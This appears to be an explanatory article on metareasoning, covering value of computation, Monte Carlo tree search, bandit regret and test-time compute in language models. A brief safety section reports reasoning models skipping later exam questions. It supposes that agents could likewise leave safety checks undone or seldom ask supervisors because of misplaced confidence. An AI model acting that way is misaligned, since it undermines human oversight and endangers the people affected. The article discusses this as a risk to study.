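# How planning agents should decide where to spend deliberation, and what that implies for safety

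## What does it mean for an agent to decide how much to think?

Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations will best inform a decision and how long to think before acting. Hay's thesis, *Principles of Metalevel Control*, starts from these two questions. The subject lies between artificial intelligence and decision theory, and it matters because no real agent has time to work out everything that bears on a choice.

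Suppose a program that plays the board game Go has ten seconds to choose a move. A Go player has about 200 possible moves at each turn, and a typical game lasts around 300 turns. Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues (2012), in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, put the number of legal move sequences at roughly 10<sup>360</sup>, so the program can examine only a tiny fraction of them. Besides choosing a move, it has to decide which continuations to examine and whether to use the full ten seconds. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, call the choice of move the object-level decision and the choice of what to explore the metalevel decision. *Metareasoning*, an introduction to the field, describes reasoning as controlling action in the world and metareasoning as controlling the reasoning.

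### What one simulated game tells the program

For decades, nobody could write a formula that judged Go positions well, and programs that used the best formulas played like beginners. (Later programs, such as AlphaGo, trained neural networks to judge positions.) Monte Carlo programs avoid the need for a formula by playing the game out. In each simulation, called a rollout, the program makes a candidate move on an imaginary board, picks random moves for both sides until the game ends, and records who won. If N(*a*) of the simulated games began with move *a*, and those games earned a total reward of W(*a*) at one point per win, the program estimates the value of *a* as W(*a*)/N(*a*).

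Winning seven of ten games gives an estimated win rate of 0.7, but with so few games the standard error is about 0.14, so the true rate could easily be 0.6 or 0.8. A thousand games would reduce the error to about 0.014. Halving the error takes four times as many games.

Even with more games, rollouts still measure how a move fares in random play, and good opponents do not play at random. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) addresses this by storing positions in a search tree, with the present position at the root and a branch for each move tried. Gelly and colleagues describe a cycle that the program repeats until it meets a stopping condition, usually a time limit. Starting at the root, it follows the highest-scoring move at each stored position. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it finishes the game with a rollout. It then updates the win and visit counts of every stored position it passed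 through and adds one new position to the tree. As the counts build up, the simulated games come to resemble sensible play, and the tree grows deeper along strong lines of play than elsewhere.

A computation is one unit of deliberation, here one simulated game. An arm is one of the options the search divides its effort among, here a candidate move. The term comes from the levers on slot machines. A sample is one result for one arm.

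Suppose that early in its ten seconds the program has simulated fifty games for each of three moves. Move A has won 35 of them, B 34 and C 10. Twenty more games for C cannot change the choice, because even if C won them all, its average would only reach 43 per cent. Twenty more games for B might change it, because B would overtake A by winning at least 16 of them, and a move that wins 68 per cent of its games does so about 18 per cent of the time. If A had won 48 of its fifty games and no other move more than 15, the program could reasonably stop there and save its time for a harder position. The value of a computation (VOC) is the improvement that the agent expects the computation to make in its final decision, minus the value of the resources it uses.

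### The same choice in a language model

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model is fixed after training, but an operator can still get better answers by using more computation on each question, which is called test-time compute. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the possible continuations of a prompt as a tree that branches at every token, and classifies methods by where in the tree they use computation.

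An agent can spend all its deliberation on one long answer. The model writes a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before it commits to a result. A controller can let the trace run on, suppress the token that would end it, append a critique, or cut it off. Each further stretch of trace is a computation. The weakness is that the model has no alternative line of reasoning to fall back on, so if it misreads the problem early, it has to notice and repair the mistake within the same trace.

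Another way is to sample several complete answers and choose among them by majority vote, with a program that checks them, or with a second model that scores them. This is closer to the Go program's repeated simulations, except that nobody lists the arms in advance, because any new sample may be an answer the model hasn't given before. Sampling also has a stopping problem. *Small RL Controller, Large Language Model* (2026) reviews some methods that stop sampling once the answers reach a set level of agreement, and others that adjust the number of samples to the difficulty of the question.

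Branching search works on unfinished answers. *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (2026) illustrates this on a hard competition problem. The researchers paused 64 parallel traces midway, ranked them with a small scorer that reads the model's internal state, and continued only from the best. Accuracy rose sharply while token use fell by roughly half. This result comes from only one problem, and the paper warns that committing too early to a single beginning easily produces confident wrong answers. MCTS also works with reasoning steps in place of moves, as in *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026).

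The weak point in this carry-over, though, is the scoring. The rules of Go determine who won a simulated game, but no such rules exist for scoring a partial proof or plan, so the search usually relies on a process reward model, which is trained to rate whether each step is sound. Hariri and colleagues point out that these ratings are only a proxy for correctness. When a program draws more candidates and always takes the one with the top score, it becomes more likely to pick an answer that scores well because of the model's errors. This kind of extra thinking can therefore reduce accuracy even when time and computing power are unlimited.

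Language-model agents also call tools to run code, query a database or open a web page. A call that only fetches information works like a simulation, and it takes time and money. A call that sends a message or deletes a file is an action in the world, even if the agent made it to learn something. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) partly accounts for this difference by requiring test domains that vary in the feedback they give and in whether an agent can undo its actions. It compares a single attempt, parallel sampling and self-revision on budgets of up to four times that of a single answer. Its starting expectation is that no single way of spending the budget will suit every task.

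### Two lines of research

The idea that a computation is itself a decision is older than any of these systems. According to Hay and colleagues, J. E. Matheson noted in 1968 that one can value an analysis like any other source of information, by how much it should improve the decision. That year, the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed controlling chess search this way. Good used the name Type II rationality for behaviour that takes into account the time and effort of reasoning, and Type I for behaviour that obeys the axioms of decision theory however much reasoning that takes.

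Interest revived in the 1980s, partly through medicine. Horvitz's *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987) started from a problem with medical expert systems. Exact inference in the probability networks they use is intractable in the worst case, and the patient may not be able to wait, so a rough answer now can be more useful than an exact one later. Horvitz therefore separated the value of a better result from the disadvantages of obtaining it, which included delay and the physician's inability to follow the reasons for a recommendation.

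Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, consider a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. She may be in mild distress or in respiratory failure, and a program has to recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. Ventilating her needlessly could mean a long hospital stay and a high risk of death from a disease such as pneumonia. Leaving respiratory failure untreated could mean cardiac arrest. The ventilator is the better choice once the probability of respiratory failure passes a threshold, and further inference would sharpen the program's estimate of that probability. But if she is in respiratory failure, treatment loses value while the program computes. The program therefore has to compare the chance that a sharper estimate will change its recommendation with the harm of waiting for one. Horvitz's thesis,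 *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, describes a program called Protos that makes this comparison and looks for the ideal moment to halt and act. Horvitz also found that it can be worthwhile to spend some of the scarce time on working out how best to solve the problem.

*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a robot that must classify objects on a conveyor belt before each one reaches the end. The objects arrive irregularly, and a longer look makes a correct classification more likely. The robot therefore needs procedures that can be interrupted at any point and still give an answer, with better answers the longer they run. Dean and Boddy named these anytime algorithms. For cases where thinking has diminishing returns, they showed how to divide the processor's time by cutting it into small slices and giving each slice to the pending object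 whose classification would gain most from it. They treated the time needed to draw up this schedule as negligible, which was fair for a handful of objects and a simple rule. Every theory of metareasoning has to make this assumption somewhere, since an agent that deliberated at length over what to deliberate about would have gained nothing.

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, brought the idea back to games. They treated each step of a search as a decision, like a move, and their program always took the step with the highest estimated utility. To make the estimate quick to compute, they valued each step as though it were the last, although they showed that this assumption is untenable in general. At Othello, the program still soundly beat alpha-beta search, the classical method that skips branches that cannot affect the result, while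 examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs judged positions with the same formula, so the advantage came from choosing which positions to examine.

The other line of research began largely independently with Kocsis and Szepesvári's *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006). Their algorithm, UCT, draws on the theory of multi-armed bandits, which concerns how a gambler should divide a run of plays among several machines with unknown payoffs. UCT treats every position in the search tree as a separate bandit problem, with the available moves as the machines. It picks the move with the highest sum of average result so far and a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the move collects samples. On randomly generated game trees, UCT converged on the correct move after about as many evaluations as alpha-beta needed, while plain Monte Carlo sampling levelled off at a substantial error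 rate. UCT also led to much stronger Go programs. Within about six years, Gelly and colleagues report, programs went from weak amateur play to professional level on the small 9×9 board and to strong amateur level on the full board.

Hay and colleagues showed in 2012 that UCT is not a practical approximation to what Good and Russell had in mind, because it borrows a rule designed for bandit problems. Bandit rules limit the losses over all the trials (cumulative regret), which suits a gambler who loses money on every pull of a bad lever. A planner that simulates a terrible move loses only computing time, usually the same amount as for a brilliant move, so it should instead minimize the shortfall of the one move it finally plays (simple regret). A planner that uses a bandit rule re-examines seemingly poor moves too rarely. It also has no rule for when to stop, because bandit theory assumes an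 endless run of plays. Kocsis and Szepesvári's UCT algorithm repeats the search until a timeout, whereas Hay and colleagues make stopping an option that the metalevel can choose at every step, alongside the simulations.

### Why the allocation matters for safety

An agent's rule for dividing up its thinking also determines what it never examines. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven reasoning models mathematics exams in which all the questions shared one token budget. The models could see how many points each question carried and could take the questions in any order, but they mostly worked from the top. In twenty-question exams, the five open-weight models gave no reasoning to 51 per cent of the questions on average, and the two DeepSeek-V4 models skipped 61 and 69 per cent. The effort a question received depended far more on its position in the list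 than on its points. If the last item on such a list were a check on whether a command would erase someone's files, the same habit would leave the check undone. This extrapolates from mathematics exams, but the habit does not depend on the subject.

The stopping rule determines when the agent acts, and so how long anyone has to intervene beforehand. It also affects whether the agent asks for help. Asking a supervisor is another way to get information. It takes time and someone's attention, and the reply may change the plan. The theory implies that an agent that weighed asking as Horvitz's program weighs further inference would ask only when it expected the reply to improve its decision enough to justify that time and attention. This is worrying because a confident agent would seldom ask, even when its confidence was misplaced. Much would also depend on how heavily the agent weighed delay.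 Horvitz worked with expert physicians to find out how they valued speed against accuracy, but an agent that learned this weighting in training might have one that nobody chose.

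## How is the value of one more computation calculated?

To decide whether another simulation is worth running, an agent has to measure the simulation's benefit and the time it takes in the same units. Hay and colleagues do this by treating deliberation itself as a decision problem, called the metalevel decision problem. They model it as a Markov decision process, the standard model of choice in stages, in which each action moves the agent from state to state and brings a reward or penalty.

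Here, a state is the list of results from the agent's computations so far, whereas in most uses of that model it is a situation in the world. The list starts empty. In each state, the agent can perform one of the available computations or stop. Each computation adds its result to the list and reduces the agent's total reward by a fixed amount *c*. The agent can't know the result in advance, but it assigns a probability to each possible result. When it stops, it takes the option with the highest estimated value, and its reward for stopping is that estimate.

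Write μ<sub>i</sub>(*s*) for the expected value of option *i* given the results in state *s*. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state. If it stops after N computations, in state S<sub>N</sub>, its value is

V = E[ max<sub>i</sub> μ<sub>i</sub>(S<sub>N</sub>) − *c*N ]

N is random because the agent decides when to stop based on what it finds. Crediting the agent with its own estimate is reasonable if its initial beliefs are accurate, because the estimate then equals the true value on average. If those beliefs are wrong, all the calculations below are wrong too.

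In this notation, the VOC compares performing a computation with stopping now:

VOC(*E*, *s*) = Q\*(*s*, *E*) − max<sub>i</sub> μ<sub>i</sub>(*s*)

Q\*(*s*, *E*) is the net value the agent can expect if it performs computation *E* and then continues in the best possible way. This is hard to calculate because the value of the first computation depends on all the later ones.

### A known option against an unknown one

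Suppose option A is worth exactly 0.5, and option B is worth 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. Before any simulation, the agent considers every win rate for B from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each simulation of B subtracts *c* = 0.01 from the agent's payoff. After *s* wins in *n* simulations, the agent's estimate of B's value under Bayes' rule is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), as if it had started with one win and one loss on record.

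At the start, both options are worth 1/2. The first simulation is equally likely to be a win or a loss. A win would raise B's value to 2/3, and the agent would choose B. A loss would lower it to 1/3, and the agent would choose A and get 1/2. The average of 2/3 and 1/2 is 7/12, which is 1/12 (about 0.083) more than the agent would get by choosing immediately. This gain exceeds the 0.01 deducted for running the simulation, so the agent should run it.

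Hay and colleagues prove two limits on how long the optimal policy can keep computing. The first applies to every problem of this kind. The policy could always stop at once, so the expected improvement in its choice must be at least *c* times the expected number of computations. That improvement cannot exceed the value of perfect information, so the expected number of computations is at most that value divided by *c*. Here, perfect information means knowing whether B would win if the agent chose it for real. The agent would take B in the half of cases where it wins and A in the rest, for an average of 0.75. This is an improvement of 0.25, which gives a limit of 25 expected simulations. But simulations can reveal only B's win rate, and an agent that knew the rate exactly would average 0.625, so the same argument gives a tighter limit of 12.5.

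This limits the average length of deliberation. In some problems a single run can still be arbitrarily long, but here each run has an upper limit too. One more simulation is most useful when the two options look equally good, and even then its value shrinks as evidence builds up. If the known option is worth λ, then after *n* simulations one more can add at most λ(1 − λ)/(*n* + 3). With λ = 0.5, this falls to 0.01 at *n* = 22. From there on, no single simulation can add more than the 0.01 deducted for running it. Hay and colleagues prove that the agent should then stop, so the optimal policy never runs more than 22 simulations.

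The cap also makes the problem solvable. A program can start from the states with 22 simulations, where simulation has to stop, and work backwards to the empty list. In this example, the best policy uses far fewer simulations than either limit allows. It simulates B twice and stops if the results agree. If they differ, it simulates B twice more, and runs a fifth and final simulation only if the results are then two wins and two losses.

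| Policy | Average number of simulations | Average payoff | Payoff minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at once | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Simulate once | 1 | 0.583 | 0.573 |
| Optimal policy | 2.8 | 0.605 | 0.577 |
| Always simulate 22 times | 22 | 0.620 | 0.400 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first simulation. An agent that always ran all 22 simulations would choose slightly better than the others but end up worse off than if it had run none.

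### Why looking one step ahead stops too early

Working backwards through every possible list of results is practical only for small problems. Russell and Wefald's Othello program used a shortcut that Hay and colleagues call the myopic policy. At every point, the agent estimates what it would gain by performing exactly one more computation and then choosing.

In the example above, the myopic policy stops after one simulation. If B won that simulation, it now stands at 2/3, and a loss in the next one would lower it to 1/2, level with A. Neither a win nor a loss would give the agent a reason to switch, so the next simulation seems worthless on its own. But two losses in a row would lower B to 2/5 and make A the better choice, and in this example that possibility justifies the extra computation.

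If A is worth 0.8, the myopic policy never simulates B, because one win would raise B's estimated value only from 0.5 to 2/3. Three straight wins would raise it to 4/5, equal to A, and a fourth would raise it to 5/6. An agent could instead simulate B until the first loss, up to four times. Every win rate is equally likely at the start, so the chance of four straight wins is 1/5. If that happens, the agent switches to B and gains 5/6 − 4/5 = 1/30. The plan's expected gain is therefore 1/5 × 1/30 = 1/150, or about 0.0067.

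The agent seldom has to run all four simulations. It always runs the first, and it runs the second, third and fourth with probability 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so it runs about 2.08 on average. At *c* = 0.001 per simulation, that subtracts 0.0021 from the expected gain, which is less than a third of it, and the plan is worthwhile for any *c* below 0.0032. An agent that valued computations myopically would stay with A however small *c* was. More generally, it would never examine an alternative to a strong default unless a single result could overturn the default.

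Hay and colleagues prove two theorems about how the myopic policy relates to the optimal one:

- If the myopic policy performs a computation in some state, the optimal policy also performs one there. A single computation that pays for itself is already better than stopping.
- If the myopic policy stops in a state and would also stop in every state that further computation could lead to, the optimal policy stops too.

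The cap of 22 comes from the second theorem. That theorem does not apply when A is worth 0.8 and *c* is 0.001, because after three straight wins a fourth simulation is worth running even if no others follow. An agent should therefore continue when the myopic value of another simulation is positive, but it may also be right to continue when that value is negative.

### Examining one option at a time

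Hay and colleagues propose a compromise, the blinkered policy, for problems in which each computation gives information about only one option. For each option, the agent finds the best plan of any length for examining that option alone, holding its estimates for all the others fixed. It then carries out the first computation of the most valuable plan and repeats the analysis with the new result.

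The blinkered policy finds the plan of up to four simulations that the myopic policy missed. It is optimal when only one option is uncertain, as in both examples above. When many are uncertain, its estimate of a computation's value always lies between the myopic estimate and the true value. It also takes little compute, because a choice among 25 uncertain moves splits into 25 problems like those above, each comparing one uncertain move with the best estimate among the rest. A program can solve these problems in advance for a range of values of the known option and look up the answers.

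It misses plans that switch from one option to another. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) gives an example based on economist Martin Weitzman's Pandora's box problem, in which an agent pays to open boxes and then keeps one prize. One box is already open and holds 10. Box 1 holds 14 or nothing, with equal probability. Box 2 holds 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. Opening either box costs 1.

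If the agent could open only one more box, it should open box 1, which would bring its average to 11, against 10.6 for box 2. The myopic policy therefore starts with box 1. So does the blinkered policy, because each box offers only one computation. But if the first box is empty, the other is worth opening. With that option included, starting with box 1 yields 11.3 on average and starting with box 2 yields 11.4. Box 1 is the worse start because, if the agent finds 14 there, box 2 is no longer worth opening and the agent gives up its chance of 18. The loss here is small, but Scully and Terenin note that in other instances the gap between one-step lookahead and the best policy can be arbitrarily large.

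Weitzman found a simple optimal rule. For each closed box, the agent calculates how large a prize it would already need to hold for opening the box to just break even. For box 1, half of (14 − *x*) must equal the cost of 1, so *x* is 12. For box 2, a fifth of (18 − *x*) must equal 1, so *x* is 13. The agent opens boxes in descending order of this number, known as the Gittins index, and stops when the best prize it has found exceeds every remaining index. Each index depends only on its own box, so the agent never has to compare whole plans.

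Weitzman's rule assumes that the agent must open a box before taking the prize. A planner doesn't have to do this. A Go program, for example, can play a move it has barely simulated. Hay and colleagues showed that no fixed ranking of this kind is optimal for metalevel decisions in general, because which of two computations is better can depend on the value of a third option. Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard if the agent may take a closed box. A method that solved every case in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) could therefore be used to solve a large class of other problems for which no polynomial-time method is known.

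The agent can get at least half of the optimal payoff by either following Weitzman's rule or taking the box with the highest average value without opening anything, whichever policy is better. Fu and colleagues also give a polynomial-time method that comes within any chosen percentage of the optimum, and *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) gives another. Both methods take longer as the permitted error shrinks.

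### A price or a budget

In all these examples, each computation reduces the agent's payoff. Many real systems have a budget instead, such as ten seconds per move or a fixed number of tokens per answer. If computations within the budget carry no penalty, the agent has no reason to stop early, because more information cannot make its choice worse on average. It only has to decide which computations to perform. Hay and colleagues note that the state must then include how much of the budget has been used, since the value of a computation depends on how many can follow it. With A at 0.8, for instance, a budget of three simulations is worth nothing, because even three wins would only bring B level with A. A budget of four is worth 1/150.

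Xie, Astudillo and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index*, connect the two arrangements. They study the search for good settings when each trial is expensive, as in tuning the training of a neural network. For Weitzman's original problem with independent boxes, they prove that the best policy under a limit on average spending is also the best policy at some price. The designer can find it by multiplying every cost by a suitable factor, which is larger for a smaller budget, and applying Weitzman's rule. A limit on average spending lets the agent stop early in unpromising cases and spend more in others. A program that has exactly ten seconds for each move can't do this, so the result does not carry over to it.

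They also criticize the popular shortcut of choosing the computation with the highest ratio of expected improvement to cost. If all computations cost the same, dividing by the cost doesn't change their ranking, so the agent makes the same choices whether each one costs 0.0001 or a million. When costs differ, the shortcut can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy because it runs too many low-cost computations that reveal little. The VOC avoids both faults because it subtracts the cost instead of dividing by it.

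If a program can save unused simulations for later moves, the natural way to measure what it gives up by running one now is by how much that simulation would improve a later decision. Hay and colleagues used this idea in Go, but they had no exact way to calculate the improvement, so they found a workable constant by trial and error.

A modest error in the penalty assigned to delay can change how long an agent should deliberate several times over. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) analyses a computation whose result improves smoothly with time. The agent should stop when the rate of improvement has fallen to the penalty per second of delay. In one of the paper's models, the value of the result after *t* seconds is 1 − e<sup>−*kt*</sup>, where *k* sets how fast it improves, and each second of delay subtracts *c*. The best stopping time is then ln(*k*/*c*)/*k*.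 With *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.04, the agent should think for 9.2 seconds. If *c* doubles, it should think for only 2.2 seconds, and the net value (the value of the result minus the total penalty) falls from 0.23 to 0.02.

### Values in a search tree

So far, the agent has made one choice and then finished. In a search tree, it will choose again after its first move, and it may think more before doing so. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Sezener and Dayan, 2020) illustrates the difference with two rooms, one containing two boxes of money and the other five. The agent picks a room and then opens one box. Suppose each box holds 100 or nothing with equal probability. If the agent has to choose a box blindly, it can expect 50 in either room. If it can look inside all the boxes after entering, it can expect 75 in the room with two and about 97 in the room with five.

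The static value of a move is its value if the agent does no more thinking after it. It equals the highest average value among the later options, which is 50 for both rooms. The dynamic value is the move's value if all uncertainty about the later options disappears before the agent chooses among them. It is calculated by taking the value of the best option in each possible outcome and averaging those values, which gives 75 and 97 for the two rooms. Sezener and Dayan prove that if the agent will perform some finite number of computations first, the move's expected value lies between its static and dynamic values. A program that scores moves by their static values therefore tends to undervalue those that leave many uncertain options open.

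Sezener and Dayan define the value of computation (VOC) as the expected rise in the value of the best available move. An older definition compares the best move after a computation with the agent's previous favourite, using the computation's result to value both. If a simulation finds a better way to follow up the favourite, the first move stays the same, so the simulation is worth nothing under the older definition, even though the agent's prospects have improved. A program that uses the older definition with static values can stop before it has found the best move, however much computation is available. The two definitions always agree when the values are dynamic.

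Using dynamic values does not fix the myopic policy in the example with A at 0.8. That example has only one decision, so the static and dynamic values are equal, and a single simulation still cannot raise the value of the best option. Dynamic values are also hard to compute, because they require the expected maximum of many uncertain quantities that may be correlated. Sezener and Dayan use an approximation, and they say that even their simpler method may be worth its overhead only if the simulations take a lot of computation.

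### The cost of deciding what to compute

All of these calculations take time, and the agent has to spend that time before it knows whether the computation is worthwhile. It could first estimate whether the calculation is worth doing, but that estimate would take time too, and so on without end.

Horvitz and Breese stop this regress by making the top-level calculation trivial. Their stopping time comes from a short formula, so they add a small constant for the time it takes to evaluate, a hundredth of a second in the example above. They use the same approach when the agent can also spend time planning how to solve the problem faster. This works when somebody already knows how quickly the result will improve, but an agent facing an unfamiliar problem usually doesn't know that.

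Without such a formula, the allocation can be very hard to work out. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, analyse three simple cases, all with a limited budget:

- **Dividing time among several problems.** A newspaper has until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and it knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, the best it can do is save 2.5 units, for example by splitting the time between two cities. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all of them on the third. The general problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but that anyone can check a proposed solution quickly. It becomes easy if thinking always has diminishing returns, as Dean and Boddy assumed for their conveyor belt, but many algorithms need a setup period before they produce anything.
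- **Dividing tests among several options.** A robot can dig at one of three sites and has time for about two tests beforehand. It should test for silver first, then for gold if it finds silver and for copper if it doesn't. Choosing the first test is NP-hard in general, even if the agent can test each option only once and each result shows the option to be worth 1 or −1.
- **Choosing questions to identify a situation.** A robot at the edge of a gap needs to know whether it faces a staircase, a hole or a canyon, and a wrong guess would destroy it. The best second question depends on the answer to the first. This problem is PSPACE-hard, which is at least as hard as NP-hard and probably much harder.

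These results concern the worst case, and Conitzer and Sandholm do not intend them as an argument against metareasoning. They leave open how hard the problems are when each computation reduces the agent's utility, instead of the total amount of computation being limited.

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) gives a more encouraging result for an agent whose world keeps changing while it thinks, such as a drone drifting in the wind or a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. At each step, the agent either runs its planning program a little longer or takes the action the program currently recommends. Lin and colleagues prove that making these choices optimally is at most polynomially harder than running the planning program to completion.

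This is consistent with Conitzer and Sandholm's result. In Lin and colleagues' model, the agent has a single planning program that runs a fixed sequence of steps, so it only has to decide when to pause and act. Conitzer and Sandholm's robots have to choose among many possible tests, and the number of combinations of results grows exponentially with the number of tests. The bound is also polynomial in the planner's full running time, which may be enormous.

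Lin and colleagues conclude that optimal metareasoning is "utterly impractical" even in their own setting. Solving the metareasoning problem takes appreciably longer than solving the planning problem, so the agent would have to divide its time between the two, which starts the regress again. Setting up the problem their way may involve running the planner to the end, and by then the agent would already have its plan. It also assumes that the agent knows in advance what the planner will do at each step. In practice, they use a myopic rule, which assumes that the agent will never think again after the next stretch of thinking. They reduce the resulting error by recalculating at every step, so an agent that continues thinking now can still continue later. Recalculating doesn't help an agent that has acted too soon if the action can't be undone.

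The problem grows if the agent must also learn how the world works. Godara and Alemán (2024) consider an agent that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and can plan ahead before each choice, in *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*. The number of metalevel states grows exponentially with the number of options and rounds. They reduce it by proving that the best policy in their model computes only when doing so changes the agent's next action. The result holds because each planning step in the model has a predictable effect. It doesn't hold for random simulations like those of option B, where an agent may reasonably look for evidence against its favourite and find none.

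A designer can also do most of the work in advance. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to select computations*, train a program to estimate the VOC from quantities that are easier to calculate. The benefit of continuing to think in the best possible way lies between the benefit of one computation (the myopic value) and the benefit of perfect information. They therefore estimate the VOC as a weighted average of the myopic value, the value of knowing everything, and the value of knowing everything about the option under examination, minus a weighted penalty for computing. The program learns good weights by training on many problems of the same kind.

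In one test, Callaway and colleagues fitted such weights directly to exact values for an agent that only had to decide when to stop. In the best fit, most of the weight went to perfect information when the penalty for each computation was low, and all of it went to the myopic value when the penalty was high. This fits the examples above, since an agent that can run only one simulation loses nothing by ignoring the ones that would follow.

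The trained program was then tested on choices among two to five options with unknown success rates, using a range of penalties for each computation. Its score after subtracting those penalties was 99.1 per cent of the best possible.

| Policy | Average score after costs |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.660 |
| Blinkered | 0.656 |
| Learned weights | 0.654 |
| Myopic | 0.60 |
| General-purpose deep reinforcement learning | 0.58 |
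| Always compute as much as possible | 0.20 |

The blinkered policy did slightly better than the learned one, but it requires each computation to inform only one option, which is rarely the case in planning. On small planning trees, where one result can affect many routes, the learned policy reached 98.4 per cent of the optimum. On a wider set of trees, the learned policy beat a version of the blinkered policy that Callaway and colleagues had adapted for planning trees.

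In another experiment, Callaway and colleagues counted the time spent on metareasoning. An emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado, and each simulation of the damage to one city takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The penalty is 1 for an unnecessary evacuation and 20 for failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits. The program needed one to three milliseconds to choose each simulation, but they counted each choice as 3.6 seconds to be safe. This reduced the number of simulations it could run over the whole day by at most one, and it still made better decisions than a manager who divided the simulations equally among the cities.

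The scenario is hypothetical, and it suits the method because the simulations take much longer than choosing among them. The 24 hours don't include training, which is worthwhile only if the agent will face many similar problems. The program also needs an exact model of its own computations, including how likely each result is and how it would change the estimates. Such a model is easy to write down for a weather simulation that reports damage or no damage.

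## Should a search minimise cumulative regret or simple regret?

Most of the methods above need a model of how likely each result is. The bandit rule inside UCT only needs every result to lie in a known range, such as 0 to 1. But the rule suits a gambler, who keeps the payoff from every play, better than a search, which only needs its final choice to be good. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), prompted by Go programs that used UCT, analysed the effects of this mismatch in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*.

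In their model, an agent faces K options. Option *i* pays μ<sub>i</sub> on average, which the agent does not know, and the best option pays μ\*. The gap Δ<sub>i</sub> = μ\* − μ<sub>i</sub> is what the agent loses by taking option *i* instead of the best one. In round *t* it samples option I<sub>t</sub>, and after *n* rounds it recommends option J<sub>n</sub>. The cumulative regret is the sum of the gaps of all the options it sampled:

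R<sub>n</sub> = Σ<sub>t=1…n</sub> (μ\* − μ<sub>I<sub>t</sub></sub>)

The simple regret is the gap of the option it recommends:

r<sub>n</sub> = μ\* − μ<sub>J<sub>n</sub></sub>

Suppose three options have average rewards of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the agent samples them 40, 30 and 30 times. Its cumulative regret is 30 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.4 = 18. If it then recommends the best option, its simple regret is zero.

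Bubeck and colleagues illustrate the difference with two kinds of trial. When doctors test treatments for a severe disease, every participant is a patient who needs a cure, so each poor treatment does harm and the cumulative regret matters. When a cosmetics company tests formulas for a skin cream, it then launches one product, and only the regret of that product matters. A search resembles the cosmetics test because usually only the move actually played earns a reward, as Tolpin and Shimony (2012) point out in *MCTS Based on Simple Regret*.

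In this model, the environment may also send a stopping signal at any time, which commits the agent to its latest recommendation. The agent therefore has to make a recommendation at the end of every round, but it need not know in advance how many rounds it will get. In Dean and Boddy's terms this is an anytime algorithm, though the agent never decides to stop.

### Why UCB seldom returns to poor options

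UCT applies a rule called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", at every position in the tree. The agent tries each option once and from then on picks the one with the highest score. In the version that Bubeck and colleagues analyse, the score of option *i* in round *t* is

B<sub>i</sub> = (average result of *i*) + √(α ln *t* / T<sub>i</sub>)

T<sub>i</sub> is the number of times the agent has sampled the option, and α is a constant above 1 that the designer chooses. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes the principle as optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent acts as though each option were as good as the evidence plausibly allows. If the option turns out to be worse, the extra samples shrink its bonus and the agent switches to another option.

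Suppose that after 1,000 samples, move A has averaged 0.7 over 900 of them and move B has averaged 0.5 over the other 100. With α = 2, A scores 0.82 and B scores 0.87, so the agent samples B next. If the split had been 700 and 300, A would have scored 0.84 and B only 0.71, and the agent would have sampled A again.

This also explains how often UCB samples a poor option. As long as every average is within its bonus of the true value, the best option scores at least μ\*, and option *i* scores at most μ<sub>i</sub> plus twice its bonus. The agent therefore stops picking option *i* once twice the bonus is smaller than the gap, which happens when T<sub>i</sub> exceeds 4α ln *n* / Δ<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>. With α = 2, the cases where an average is off by more than its bonus add at most two samples to the expected total.

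For a gap of 0.2 and α = 2, the limit is about 1,980 samples when *n* is 20,000 and only about 2,900 when *n* is two million. With two million samples, uniform sampling, which takes the options in turn, would give each of ten options 200,000.

No sensible rule can make cumulative regret grow more slowly than logarithmically. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi set out a proof that goes back to Lai and Robbins in 1985. An option that looks poor might be the best one, so an agent that does reasonably well in every possible world has to sample it often enough to rule this out, and the required number of samples grows with ln *n*. If the best option wins 70 per cent of the time and another wins 50 per cent, the agent needs roughly 11.5 ln *n* samples of the weaker one in the long run. The limit for UCB given above is 200 ln *n* in this case, which has the same form but a much larger constant.

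### What low cumulative regret costs

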